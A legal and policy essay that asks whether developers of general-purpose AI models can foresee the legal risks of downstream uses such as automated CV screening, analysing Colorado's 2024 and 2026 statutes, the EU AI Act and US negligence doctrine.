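# Can developers of general-purpose AI models foresee the legal risks of uses they never see?

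## What a developer would have to know in advance

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as writing, translating, programming or summarising, and can run inside many different products. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the best-known ones. Thousands of other organisations use these models in banks, hospitals, schools and personnel departments, where laws on discrimination, privacy, credit or medical care may apply. When one of these uses breaks the law, people ask whether the company that trained the model should have foreseen it. Legislators in the European Union and some US states have begun to base legal duties on the answer, so it matters what the company could know at release and what it could only guess.

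### From the developer to the job applicant

The developer is the company that trains and releases the model (in EU law, the model's "provider"). An integrator builds the model into its own product, and a deployer uses that product in its work. The result affects a person who usually had no say in any of these steps.

Suppose a developer sells access to its model through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. A recruitment-software firm, the integrator, writes a program that sends the model each CV with the job description and an instruction to score the candidate from 1 to 10. An employer, the deployer, buys the program, gets 400 applications for one post, and sets the program to reject everyone who scores below 6. An applicant who scores 5 gets a rejection email and may never learn that a language model was involved.

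Whether this rejection was lawful depends in large part on choices the developer didn't make. The recruitment firm wrote the instruction and decided whether the model gets the applicant's name, address and year of graduation. The employer set the cut-off and decided whether a person reviews the rejected applications. But the developer chose the training data and methods, and if the model scores two otherwise identical CVs differently because of the name at the top, it may well have had that tendency before the firm started using it.

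Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe the same chain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, but call the integrator the "deployer" and the employer the "user". In their account, developers understand their models' limits and known failure modes but don't know how the models are actually used. The employer knows its own use best but may be unaware of a failure that someone further up the chain has already found. Companies in the chain often keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons.

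Testing each part separately doesn't solve this problem. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe a hypothetical workplace support chatbot. An employee types that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the combined messages as a mental health crisis, a language model writes a caring reply to the crisis, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. A test of the language model alone would probably find nothing wrong with it. The parts can also change without notice. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives an example that fits the recruitment firm rather well, in which a flaw in a model update can spread to countless products downstream when companies communicate poorly.

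### Two opening positions

Developers and their trade associations say nobody can know every use of a general-purpose model. Colorado has a law on automated decisions about jobs, credit and similar matters. The software industry association BSA asked the state to clarify that a company is not a "developer" under that law if it makes a general-purpose tool that another company uses to influence such a decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado ADMT Comments* make a similar request. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) expect that regulation of upstream developers will be necessary, but they also think it unlikely that those developers can predict the risks of every downstream modification.

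The opposing position is that developers know their model better than its buyers do, and that only they can fundamentally change how it works. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the median rating of general-purpose developers' responsibility was 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all of 24 risks. "They are the best point of intervention," one expert wrote. These ratings are opinions about who should act. They don't show that developers can predict anything in particular, and governments and regulators got similarly high ratings. Grimmelmann and Widder make a more useful argument in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*. They find it puzzling that a technology's harmless uses should excuse its maker from responsibility for the harmful ones, and they identify six factors that explain when the excuse is persuasive.

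Both positions can be true, because a developer can know a great deal about how its model scores CVs without knowing that a particular employer rejects every applicant who scores below 6.

### What each form of release lets the developer see

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists levels of access to models, from apps where people can only type into a window to models whose weights, code and data anyone may download. How much the developer sees of the recruitment tool depends heavily on the model's level of access.

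A developer can see the most when people use its own app. If the employer pastes the CVs into the developer's chatbot instead of using the recruitment software, the developer holds the CVs, the request and the advice. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for sorting such conversations into topics without staff having to read millions of them. The published results covered the free and Pro plans but not business plans or API customers. Even in its own app, the developer can't see what happens after a conversation ends. In a June report on the use of its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) counted a surge of tax questions before the US filing deadline, but wrote that it had previously lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside user sessions. It launched a survey to find out more.

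When the recruitment firm uses the API, its requests pass through the developer's servers. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. During that time, the developer might have the instruction, the CV and the score of 5. It would not have the rejection email, or the cut-off of 6 if that number is stored in the recruitment program. Some customers get approval to keep their content out of the logs, and they become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies.

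A developer can store logs without reading them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 9, 2026, requires 30 days' retention for the company's most capable models, even for customers who had arranged for none. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text, and human review happens only through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag. Many businesses still found this hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes a compromise in which customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts and alerts go to their own staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. The examples Anthropic gives of what its monitoring looks for are offensive cyber or biological capabilities and stolen credentials, and don't include unlawful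 hiring.

If the recruitment firm rents the model from a cloud company instead, the developer may see less still. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, the cloud company processes the data. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days for most customers and may have people review what its classifiers flag. It does not share the retained text with the model's developer, so the developer holds none of the text even though the model, the CVs and the employer are the same as before. For this sort of reason, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts anyone who makes a general-purpose model available to others as a provider, including model-sharing hubs, whether or not they trained it.

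Anybody can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that developers then can't observe or trace the model's ultimate use. The framework was produced by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that knows the problem from releasing such models itself. It adds that even companies selling through APIs have a view of downstream uses that "remains narrow". According to Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, the host has usage data when an integrator runs an open-weight model on rented servers, but nobody outside the integrator has it when the model runs on the integrator's own machines. Information from the developer may also fail to reach downstream users. The documentation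 template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) assumes that people will modify and re-release a model several times, and that its documentation may be lost or become outdated along the way.

### Three unknowns

Violation risk is the probability that a given use of a model breaks a law that applies to it. To put a figure on this for a whole model, a developer would need to know how likely each use is, which law applies to it and where, and how often that use, in that set-up, breaks the law. As a sum over uses:

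R = Σ P(use) × P(law applies | use) × P(violation | use, set-up)

The vertical bar means "given". If the shares P(use) add up to one, R is the chance that a use picked at random from everything people do with the model breaks a law. "Set-up" means the instruction, the input data, the cut-off, any human check, and whatever else the recruitment firm and the employer chose.

The formula slightly understates what a developer would have to know. CV screening can be set up in thousands of ways, so the rate for CV screening as a whole is an average weighted by the share of employers who use each set-up. The last factor therefore depends on those shares, which are also unknown. Several laws can also apply to one use. A developer could compute a separate R for each law, but their sum would be the expected number of violations per use, which is higher than the chance of at least one violation whenever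 a single rejection can break two laws.

A developer can estimate P(use) for its own app and, with gaps, for its own API, though before release it has only the records of earlier models. The estimate is less difficult than the word "general-purpose" suggests because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, these models could in theory serve almost every domain but in practice have "a more particular usage distribution". However, the common uses need not be the legally risky ones. Screening job applicants could make up a large part of R even if it were a tiny share of traffic. Stein and colleagues list the data that would help: volume by industry and by region, and the purpose of a request, such as CV screening. The host usually has the volume data, but usually only the maker of the application knows the purpose. A developer that sells through a cloud company depends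 on both of them for this information.

Estimating P(law applies | use) is mostly legal research, which a developer's lawyers can do for any decision and place they are given. But they don't know where the employer is, or whether the score rejects applicants or only sorts applications for a human reader. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains that whether a model is "high-risk" under the EU's act depends on its specific use. One of the paper's examples of an integrator is a recruitment firm that builds a model into a screening product.

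The developer's knowledge of its model helps most in estimating the remaining term, P(violation | use, set-up). Before release, and without asking anyone, it can build a mock screening tool, run thousands of test CVs through it and compare the scores of different groups. But this tests only the mock tool, and Neumann and Singh's objection still applies to everything the real tool adds. The objection is stronger for AI agents, which may pick their own tools while they work, so the set-up can change from one run to the next. A difference in scores is also only evidence of discrimination and does not by itself establish a violation.

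Strictly speaking, then, the developer can measure on its own only how the model behaves in a named use and a set-up that it has specified. It cannot measure any of the three factors for the world at large by itself.

### Putting the use in an "if"

That one measurement may be enough for a useful conditional risk statement, which is a developer's statement of how likely a violation is if someone uses the model for a named task in a named way. For the recruitment tool, it might be that if an employer in this state uses this instruction to score CVs for office jobs, leaves the names in, and automatically rejects applicants below a fixed score, the chance of unlawful discrimination is about X%. The developer doesn't need to estimate P(use), because the statement applies only to people who use the model this way. Naming the place and the decision settles which law applies, so only the last factor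 remains.

This is also the right quantity for the employer, which doesn't care how many other companies screen CVs. Its own P(use) is one, and its lawyers can find out which laws bind it, but it lacks the knowledge about the model that Reed and colleagues place at the other end of the chain. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM tools that already go some way in this direction by taking a description of a use case and picking out the risks most relevant to it. The tools don't do the hard part, which is to put a probability of breaking the law on each risk.

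The conditional form also helps to separate two claims that people confuse when they argue about foresight. The first is that someone will use the model to screen job applicants. Stein and colleagues wrote about recruiters doing this in 2024, and no developer could now plausibly call it a surprise. The second is that a particular employer's screening will be unlawful, or that one in ten employers' will be, which doesn't follow from the first. In law, "foreseeable" generally means what a reasonable person in the developer's position should have expected, so it matters a great deal whether the developer should have expected a type of use or a rate of violation.

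Some proposals already divide the work this way. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) makes identifying "reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses" a separate task, and leaves the companies that build and run the final application to establish its specific context and manage the risks they are best placed to know about. Teichmann likewise expects developers to foresee generic risks, and employers to foresee and check for discrimination in their own hiring.

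A conditional statement is useful only to the extent that its conditions match what the employer actually does. If someone changes the instruction or fine-tunes the model (trains it further on other data), the figure may no longer hold. The recruitment firm also has to pass the statement on, and it may not want to. Twenty uses with ten set-ups each in fifty jurisdictions would require 10,000 statements, so a developer would have to choose a few. That choice requires some foresight about use, but only enough to list the classes of use that are both likely and heavily regulated, such as screening job applicants.

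## What statutes ask of the developer

Under the statutes of Colorado and the European Union, a developer's obligations depend on what it intended, what it knew and, in some clauses, what it should have expected. Neither requires a developer to estimate how often a use of its model will break the law. In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a law that relied heavily on foreseeability. In 2026, before that law had taken effect, the legislature replaced it with one based on intention and knowledge.

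### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered any AI system that, once deployed, makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. A decision is consequential if it significantly affects a person's access to a job, education, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or what the person pays for them. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the bill was the first comprehensive US state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of such systems.

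The developer had to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination" arising from the system's intended and contracted uses. The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so a risk of it was a risk that somebody would break discrimination law. This is violation risk, though the Act did not use that term, but a developer could have described it in words without quantifying it.

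The duty of care required developers to foresee risks, but only from uses they had intended and contracted for. A separate clause required a general statement of the system's "reasonably foreseeable uses", including uses the developer did not want. The developer behind the recruitment tool could easily have written that statement. The risk would have been harder to foresee, because it depends on the set-up. It's also unclear whether the duty of care covered CV screening at all. A developer that sells API access for any lawful purpose has arguably contracted for CV screening, or arguably has never thought about it.

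The Act also imposed duties a developer can meet without knowing its customers. A developer had to describe how it had tested the system for discrimination before release, what it had done about the risks it found, and how a person should monitor the system in use. If it later discovered that a deployed system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of. A developer that followed these rules got a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, so the state would have had to prove otherwise.

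As introduced, the bill had separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, including producing documents that would let other companies understand a model's capabilities and limitations. The legislature dropped these duties before passage. General-purpose developers then had to work out how definitions written for finished products applied to them, and the 2026 Act has the same problem.

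### What the replacement changed

Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which is "covered" when someone uses it to materially influence a consequential decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the law as narrower than its "never implemented" predecessor, and the narrowing is drastic for developers.

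| Matter | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination risks | None |
| Uses to describe | Reasonably foreseeable uses, and known harmful or inappropriate ones | Intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate ones |
| Limits and risks to disclose | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known |
| Discrimination tests before release | Developer describes them to the deployer | No requirement |
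| Discrimination found after release | Developer tells the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days | No requirement |
| Model built into another product without the developer's actual knowledge | No exemption | Exempt |

The new Act doesn't use the words "reasonably foreseeable". It keeps one objective standard, in the rule on updates. A developer must notify deployers of a change if it "knows or reasonably should know" that the change is likely to affect the system's outputs in a way that matters for the intended use. The standard is sensible there because a developer can run the same test CVs through the old and new versions of its model without knowing anything about the employer.

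The Act can also put developers that test their models at a disadvantage. A developer must disclose known limitations and risks but has no duty to look for them. Suppose one developer tests its model on CV scoring and finds that it gives lower scores to CVs with some names. If it sells the model for hiring, it must disclose that risk. A competitor that sells the same kind of model for hiring but never runs the test has no known risk to disclose. Under the 2024 Act, the competitor would have had to describe its testing, and admitting that it had done none would have suggested that it had not met its duty of reasonable care.

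These duties may not apply to the general-purpose developer. The recruitment-software firm is plainly a "developer" in Colorado's sense, because it sells a covered ADMT. The company that trained the underlying model is more likely to count as the maker of a component. A component maker is a developer only if it designed, marketed, documented, configured or contracted the component for use in a covered ADMT. Even then, the Act exempts the maker if someone built the component into a covered ADMT without the maker's actual knowledge. The Act also exempts an earlier developer if an unaffiliated company modified the developer's system in a way that changed its intended use. Turning a general model into a hiring product could fairly be described that way.

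However, the definitions leave a gap, which explains why BSA wanted a clarification. Anyone who offers a covered ADMT is a developer, and an ADMT becomes covered because of how somebody uses it. If a general-purpose model counts as an ADMT in its own right, its maker can become a developer when an employer uses the model to reject applicants. Later sections of the Act limit the documentation duties to uses for which the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system, or to cases where it becomes aware of consequential decisions that fit the intended and contracted uses. So if a developer's abuse monitoring catches an employer screening CVs in breach of its terms, the developer doesn't owe that employer any documents.

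"Actual knowledge" is unclear too. A developer may know that many customers build hiring tools on its model without knowing that a particular recruitment firm is one of them. The exemption covers a component "integrated into a covered ADMT" without the maker's knowledge, which suggests that the maker loses the exemption only if it knows about the particular product. On that reading, foreseeing the general type of use would not disqualify a developer. If general awareness were enough to disqualify it, almost no large developer that markets its model for such uses could claim the exemption.

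### Liability for the rejected applicant

Suppose the applicant who scored 5 sues under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law. The 2026 Act lets a court hold both the employer, as deployer, and the developer liable, and divides fault according to each one's share in the violation. But the developer is liable under this section only to the extent that the employer used the system in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for" and the system materially influenced the decision.

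Fault can therefore depend heavily on the developer's sales material. Suppose two developers' models score CVs identically, but one developer's website promotes faster hiring and includes a sample instruction for ranking candidates, while the other advertises a model that is good at reading documents. If an employer used either model to reject the same applicant, the first developer may share the fault and the second probably doesn't, even though both were equally able to foresee the problem.

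The word "documented" could cause trouble for a developer that tries to be helpful. If it publishes a conditional risk statement with test results for CV scoring, a recommended instruction and a warning against automatic cut-offs, a plaintiff could argue that it has documented CV scoring as a use. The developer would answer that it documented a hazard, and it could strengthen that answer by listing automatic rejection as an inappropriate use. Still, a cautious lawyer might well advise it to publish nothing, and the employer would then lose the information it most needs.

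The Act limits how far a developer can escape liability. A contract can't make the employer pay for the developer's own discriminatory acts, or the developer pay for the employer's, if the developer intended the use or sold its product for it. For unintended uses, the developer may keep such an indemnity only if it complied with the documentation section. The Act also doesn't affect other claims, including product liability claims, where courts apply their own tests of foreseeability. It creates no new right to sue, so only the attorney general can enforce the documentation duties. The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to cure a violation that can be cured, unless the company violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly.

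### The chatbot exemption

Both Acts exempt some chatbots, but on quite different conditions. The 2024 version exempted technology that answers people's questions in natural language under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content. Even with such a policy, the exemption lapsed if people used the deployed chatbot in a way that made it the maker of a consequential decision or a substantial factor in one.

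The 2026 version sets two conditions. Nobody may have contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy, which is the developer's list of forbidden or restricted uses, must prohibit using the technology's output in one. A policy that allows use in hiring decisions as long as a person reviews them doesn't seem to be enough, because it permits a use that the statute requires it to prohibit.

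An employer might ignore such a policy and paste 400 CVs into the chatbot. The statute refers to technology not intended "by a person" for consequential decisions, but it doesn't specify which person. If the employer's intention counts, the chatbot loses the exemption as soon as the employer misuses it. The exemption would then protect only chatbots that nobody uses for consequential decisions, and those were never covered anyway. If only the developer's intention counts, the exemption has a real effect but is too broad, because a chatbot that meets both conditions isn't an ADMT at all. An employer that broke the developer's rules would then also escape its duties under the Act to tell applicants about the technology and offer them a human review.

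The broader reading seems better, since the legislature is very unlikely to have wanted that result. This reading adds little to the developer's burden, because the limits on documentation and liability still protect the developer from uses it never offered.

### Rules still in draft

The attorney general must adopt rules on consumers' notices and rights by January 1, 2027, and may adopt others, for example on what it means to "materially influence" a decision. The Colorado Department of Law took informal comments until July 13, 2026, and filed a first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on August 11. Byte Back reported that this draft extended obligations to "midstream developers", a term that presumably describes companies like the recruitment-software firm. An interim draft followed on October 6 and a public hearing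 on October 26. No final rules appear to have come out by early December, less than a month before the Act takes effect.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce submitted its objections for the hearing in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The attorney general has said that enforcement will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw points out that this promise doesn't bind anyone later, and asks for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

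Two of Crenshaw's objections bear on foresight. One concerns the interim draft's presumption that a system's output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person affected, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw says this confuses correlation with causation, since a reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. This is fair for a careful reviewer, and the draft lets companies rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. The objection doesn't help the employer in the recruitment example, whose software rejects everyone who scores below 6 without human review.

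The draft also presumes that a deployer knows the source of any information a vendor uses on its behalf, even when the vendor got it from someone else. Crenshaw calls such tracing infeasible for companies with complicated supply chains. The presumption looks odd beside the Act's component exemption, which lets a model's developer rely on not knowing what its direct customers do, while an employer would have to know about suppliers several steps removed. A developer that sells API access can write questions into its contracts, just as an employer can when it buys from a vendor.

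### xAI's list of uses

Five weeks before the governor signed the replacement, xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block the 2024 Act. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleges that the Act was unconstitutionally vague because it did not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination". It also objects that the Act applied no matter "how foreseeable the AI use is".

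According to the same complaint, personnel staff can use Grok to screen and summarise résumés, write interview questions and analyse candidates' social media profiles. Mortgage brokers can use it to process documents, run fraud checks and speed up underwriting, the step where a lender decides whether to accept a borrower. Healthcare providers can use it to draft discharge summaries and get help with medical images. The complaint then states flatly that Grok is a high-risk system under the Act, because people use it to make consequential decisions or rely on it as a substantial factor in them.

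xAI, which develops a general-purpose model, listed several heavily regulated uses in a court filing and applied one of the supposedly undefined terms to its own product. That makes it hard to argue that nobody could foresee such uses. xAI had a reason to list many uses, because a company can challenge a law before enforcement only if the law arguably applies to it. Most developers have the opposite incentive. But xAI's reason for listing the uses doesn't make them less foreseeable.

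But the list doesn't defeat the vagueness claim. xAI can know that recruiters screen résumés with Grok without knowing which differences in outcome a Colorado court would call unlawful, or how many recruiters would produce them. The complaint concedes that xAI can foresee this kind of use but leaves open how often it would violate the law. The 2024 Act would have required developers to take care over such violations because they could foresee the use, at least for intended and contracted uses, with penalties that xAI puts at $20,000 per violation.

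The federal government had also criticized the Act. According to xAI, a December 2025 White House executive order named it and warned that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, to explain when state laws requiring changes to truthful AI outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception. The argument for such a conflict is much weaker under the 2026 Act, which has no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and mainly requires documents, notices, corrections and human review.

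### What EU law requires for the model itself

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system built on it. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The model's developer has duties under Article 53 regardless of which systems others build.

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer to give documentation to companies that intend to integrate the model into their systems. The documentation must enable them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to comply with their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum content:

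- the tasks the model is intended to perform, and the kinds of systems it can go into
- the acceptable use policy, the licence, the release date and the methods of distribution
- the architecture, the number of parameters, the input and output formats and their maximum size
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, the relevant software versions, and the technical means needed to integrate it
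- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, where applicable, and how the developer curated them

The EU's voluntary code of practice has a Model Documentation Form for this information. The minimum list in Annex XII doesn't include foreseeable uses, discrimination test results or the chance of a violation. A recruitment firm could receive every item on the list and still not know whether the model scores otherwise identical CVs differently by name. The firm could argue that the general requirement goes further, because it can't comply with its own duties without knowing the model's limitations. That argument is reasonable, but the developer can answer that it has supplied everything on the list. Trade secrets also have some protection.

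A developer can be exempt from even this duty if it releases the model as free and open source and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers therefore often have the fewest documentation duties for the form of release where they see the least of their users.

### Who takes over the duties for a high-risk system

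The AI Act places its strictest duties on the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. A recruitment firm that sells such software is its provider, and Article 9 requires the firm to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. This duty resembles the one Colorado abandoned, but it applies to a company that knows the instruction and the input data.

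If an employer uses a general chatbot instead of recruitment software, Article 25 of the EU AI Act determines who has the provider's duties. A deployer or other company takes them over if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that screens CVs with a chatbot not intended for hiring falls into the last group and takes on duties designed for a software manufacturer. The original provider must cooperate and hand over information unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

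Whether the chatbot is high-risk then depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposed a strict reading for systems with many purposes. Under paragraph 12, if the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not "consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the intended purpose would be deemed to include high-risk uses, especially where the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding these uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them.

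A developer that advertises its chatbot as an assistant for every kind of office work, and never mentions hiring, would be the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to foresee the risks of using the chatbot in hiring, because it could foresee that use and did not exclude it.

There is a decent legal argument against paragraph 12. The statute refers to uses the provider has *specified*, and it is a stretch to say that a company specifies hiring by not mentioning it. Article 25 also implies that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk until a deployer changes their purpose, which would rarely happen if broad marketing already made them high-risk. But a company that tells the public its product can do anything has made a statement about its use, and it would be strange if the vaguest marketing carried the fewest duties. The Commission's argument seems somewhat stronger where the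 marketing really is unlimited than where the developer only offers a model that can do many things.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The compliance software company Secure Privacy reports that the consultation ran until July 23, 2026 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. That version does not seem to have appeared by early December.

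In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June. Late technical standards were one of the reasons. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for uses such as hiring now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The chapter on general-purpose models, including Article 53, has applied since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

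### Silence, disclaimers and ignorance

The three regimes give a developer very different reasons to speak, to forbid a use or to find out what its customers are doing. The table applies the regimes to hiring. The EU column covers a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, and assumes that paragraph 12 is kept. The duties for the model itself are the same in every row.

| What the developer does | Colorado 2024 | Colorado 2026 | EU, with the draft guidelines |
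|---|---|---|---|
| Advertises broadly and never mentions hiring | Must still describe hiring as a foreseeable use | Probably has no duties for hiring | Has high-risk duties |
| Forbids hiring in its terms but promotes it elsewhere | May narrow its duty of care | Has duties, because marketing is enough | Has high-risk duties |
| Forbids hiring everywhere, consistently | Narrows its duty of care, but must still describe foreseeable uses | Has almost no duties for hiring | Avoids high-risk duties |
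| Never finds out that a customer uses the model for hiring | Gains nothing if it should have expected the risk | May be exempt as a component maker | Gains nothing |

The current laws differ most in how they treat a developer's silence. A developer that sells in both Colorado and Europe can't use its Colorado strategy in its European documents. If it publishes one set of documents worldwide, the stricter European reading will probably determine what they contain, and Colorado employers would then be somewhat better informed than Colorado's statute requires.

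Only the 2026 Act makes it an advantage for a developer not to know how its model is used, and a developer can arrange not to know. It can sell through a cloud company that shares none of the text with it, or let customers hold their own logs. Companies have good privacy and security reasons for both, so nobody should infer bad faith from either. But the Act does nothing to make a developer ask a recruitment-software firm what it is building, and the developer could lose its exemption by learning the answer. The legislature could easily have written "knew or should have known" here, as it did for updates.

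One might say in the developer's defense that an honest ban is better than a dishonest one, so the consistent ban worries me less as a legal device than as a source of information.

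## How courts decide what was foreseeable

Colorado's 2026 Act leaves product liability and other older claims to the courts. A person harmed by a model's output may therefore be able to sue under doctrines that judges developed for railways, cars and video recorders. Among these doctrines, negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have expected, product liability depends mainly on the product, and liability for helping someone else break the law usually requires knowledge or intention.

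### Where negligence law uses foresight

To win a negligence case, an injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused their injury, and that the link between the breach and the injury is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible, which is called proximate cause. US courts consider foreseeability under duty, breach and proximate cause, but they don't apply the same test to all three (Abungu, 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*).

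Judges decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care. In MacPherson v. Buick (1916), the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a car maker owed care even to people who hadn't bought the car from it, because it could foresee that a badly made car would injure them. Twelve years later, in Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad, he used foreseeability to reject a claim. A railway guard had caused a parcel of fireworks to fall, and the explosion injured a woman some distance away. Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have expected the guard's act to endanger her. The dissenting judge thought that people owe care to everyone, and that foreseeability should only limit which of the resulting harms they are responsible for. American courts still disagree, with most states using foreseeability to decide duty, while Arizona and Wisconsin have stopped doing so.

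Breach is usually for the jury, which considers how likely an injury was from the viewpoint of a reasonable person in the defendant's position, how severe it could be, and what precautions were available. Lawyers often summarise this with a formula from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), under which a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the injury and L the size of the loss. Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, but doing so shows how much a developer would need to know. Suppose a test that swaps the names on CVs costs $50,000, a wrongful rejection costs the applicant $5,000, and the model scores a million CVs a year. If the test would prevent every wrongful rejection for a year, the losses it prevents exceed its cost when there would have been more than ten such rejections, or one in 100,000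 CVs. The developer therefore needs only a rough idea of how many CVs the model scores and good reason to think the rate of wrongful rejection is above one in 100,000, which is much easier to know than the actual rate.

The jury also decides proximate cause by asking whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless.

In practice, a rejected applicant's negligence claim would usually fail before this point, because a lost job opportunity is an economic loss and negligence law mostly protects people from physical injury. Abungu discusses only personal injury. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury, but only when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. The recruitment example still illustrates the reasoning, which would be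 the same for a hospital tool that sends a sick patient home.

### The level of description

Lawyers for the applicant and the developer could agree on every fact and still disagree about foreseeability, because each would describe the harm differently. Here are four true descriptions of the same rejection, from the broadest to the narrowest:

- Somebody used the model to make a decision about a person, and the decision was unfair.
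- An employer scored CVs with the model, and applicants from one group got lower scores than equally qualified people.
- A hiring tool gave lower scores to CVs with certain names when its instruction asked for a single number from 1 to 10.
- An employer rejected this applicant because a model update had lowered such scores by one point and the cut-off happened to be 6.

Any developer should have expected some unfair decisions, but none could have predicted the one-point drop at an employer with that particular cut-off. Anyone who has followed the subject could foresee lower scores for one group, since Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm that disadvantaged women years before today's models existed. But a developer can discover the effect of names under a particular instruction only by testing. A rule about what the developer *knew*, such as Colorado's duty to disclose known risks, excuses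 a developer that never ran the test, while a rule about what it *should have known* may not.

Courts are most generous to the injured person at the breach stage, where most courts don't require the exact injury to be foreseeable. In an example Abungu borrows from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because both created the same range of dangers.

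Courts are less consistent at the duty stage. Cardi reviewed cases from every US jurisdiction and found that most courts look at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Others ask whether the conduct created a class of risk that includes the injury, but must then examine the particular facts to decide whether it does. Only a handful consistently ask about the general type of harm alone. Proximate cause is also harder to establish than its formula suggests, because a claim can fail if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was too unexpected.

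However, in two of the cases Abungu cites on this point, the courts held that the injuries were foreseeable. In one, a collision derailed a railway engine, which careened around a circular track and struck a passenger in another crash. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. An employer's use of an automatic cut-off to handle 400 applications is an ordinary event compared with a runaway engine. The employer's decision wouldn't necessarily protect the developer, because the earlier party often remains responsible despite an intervening act if the result was predictable.

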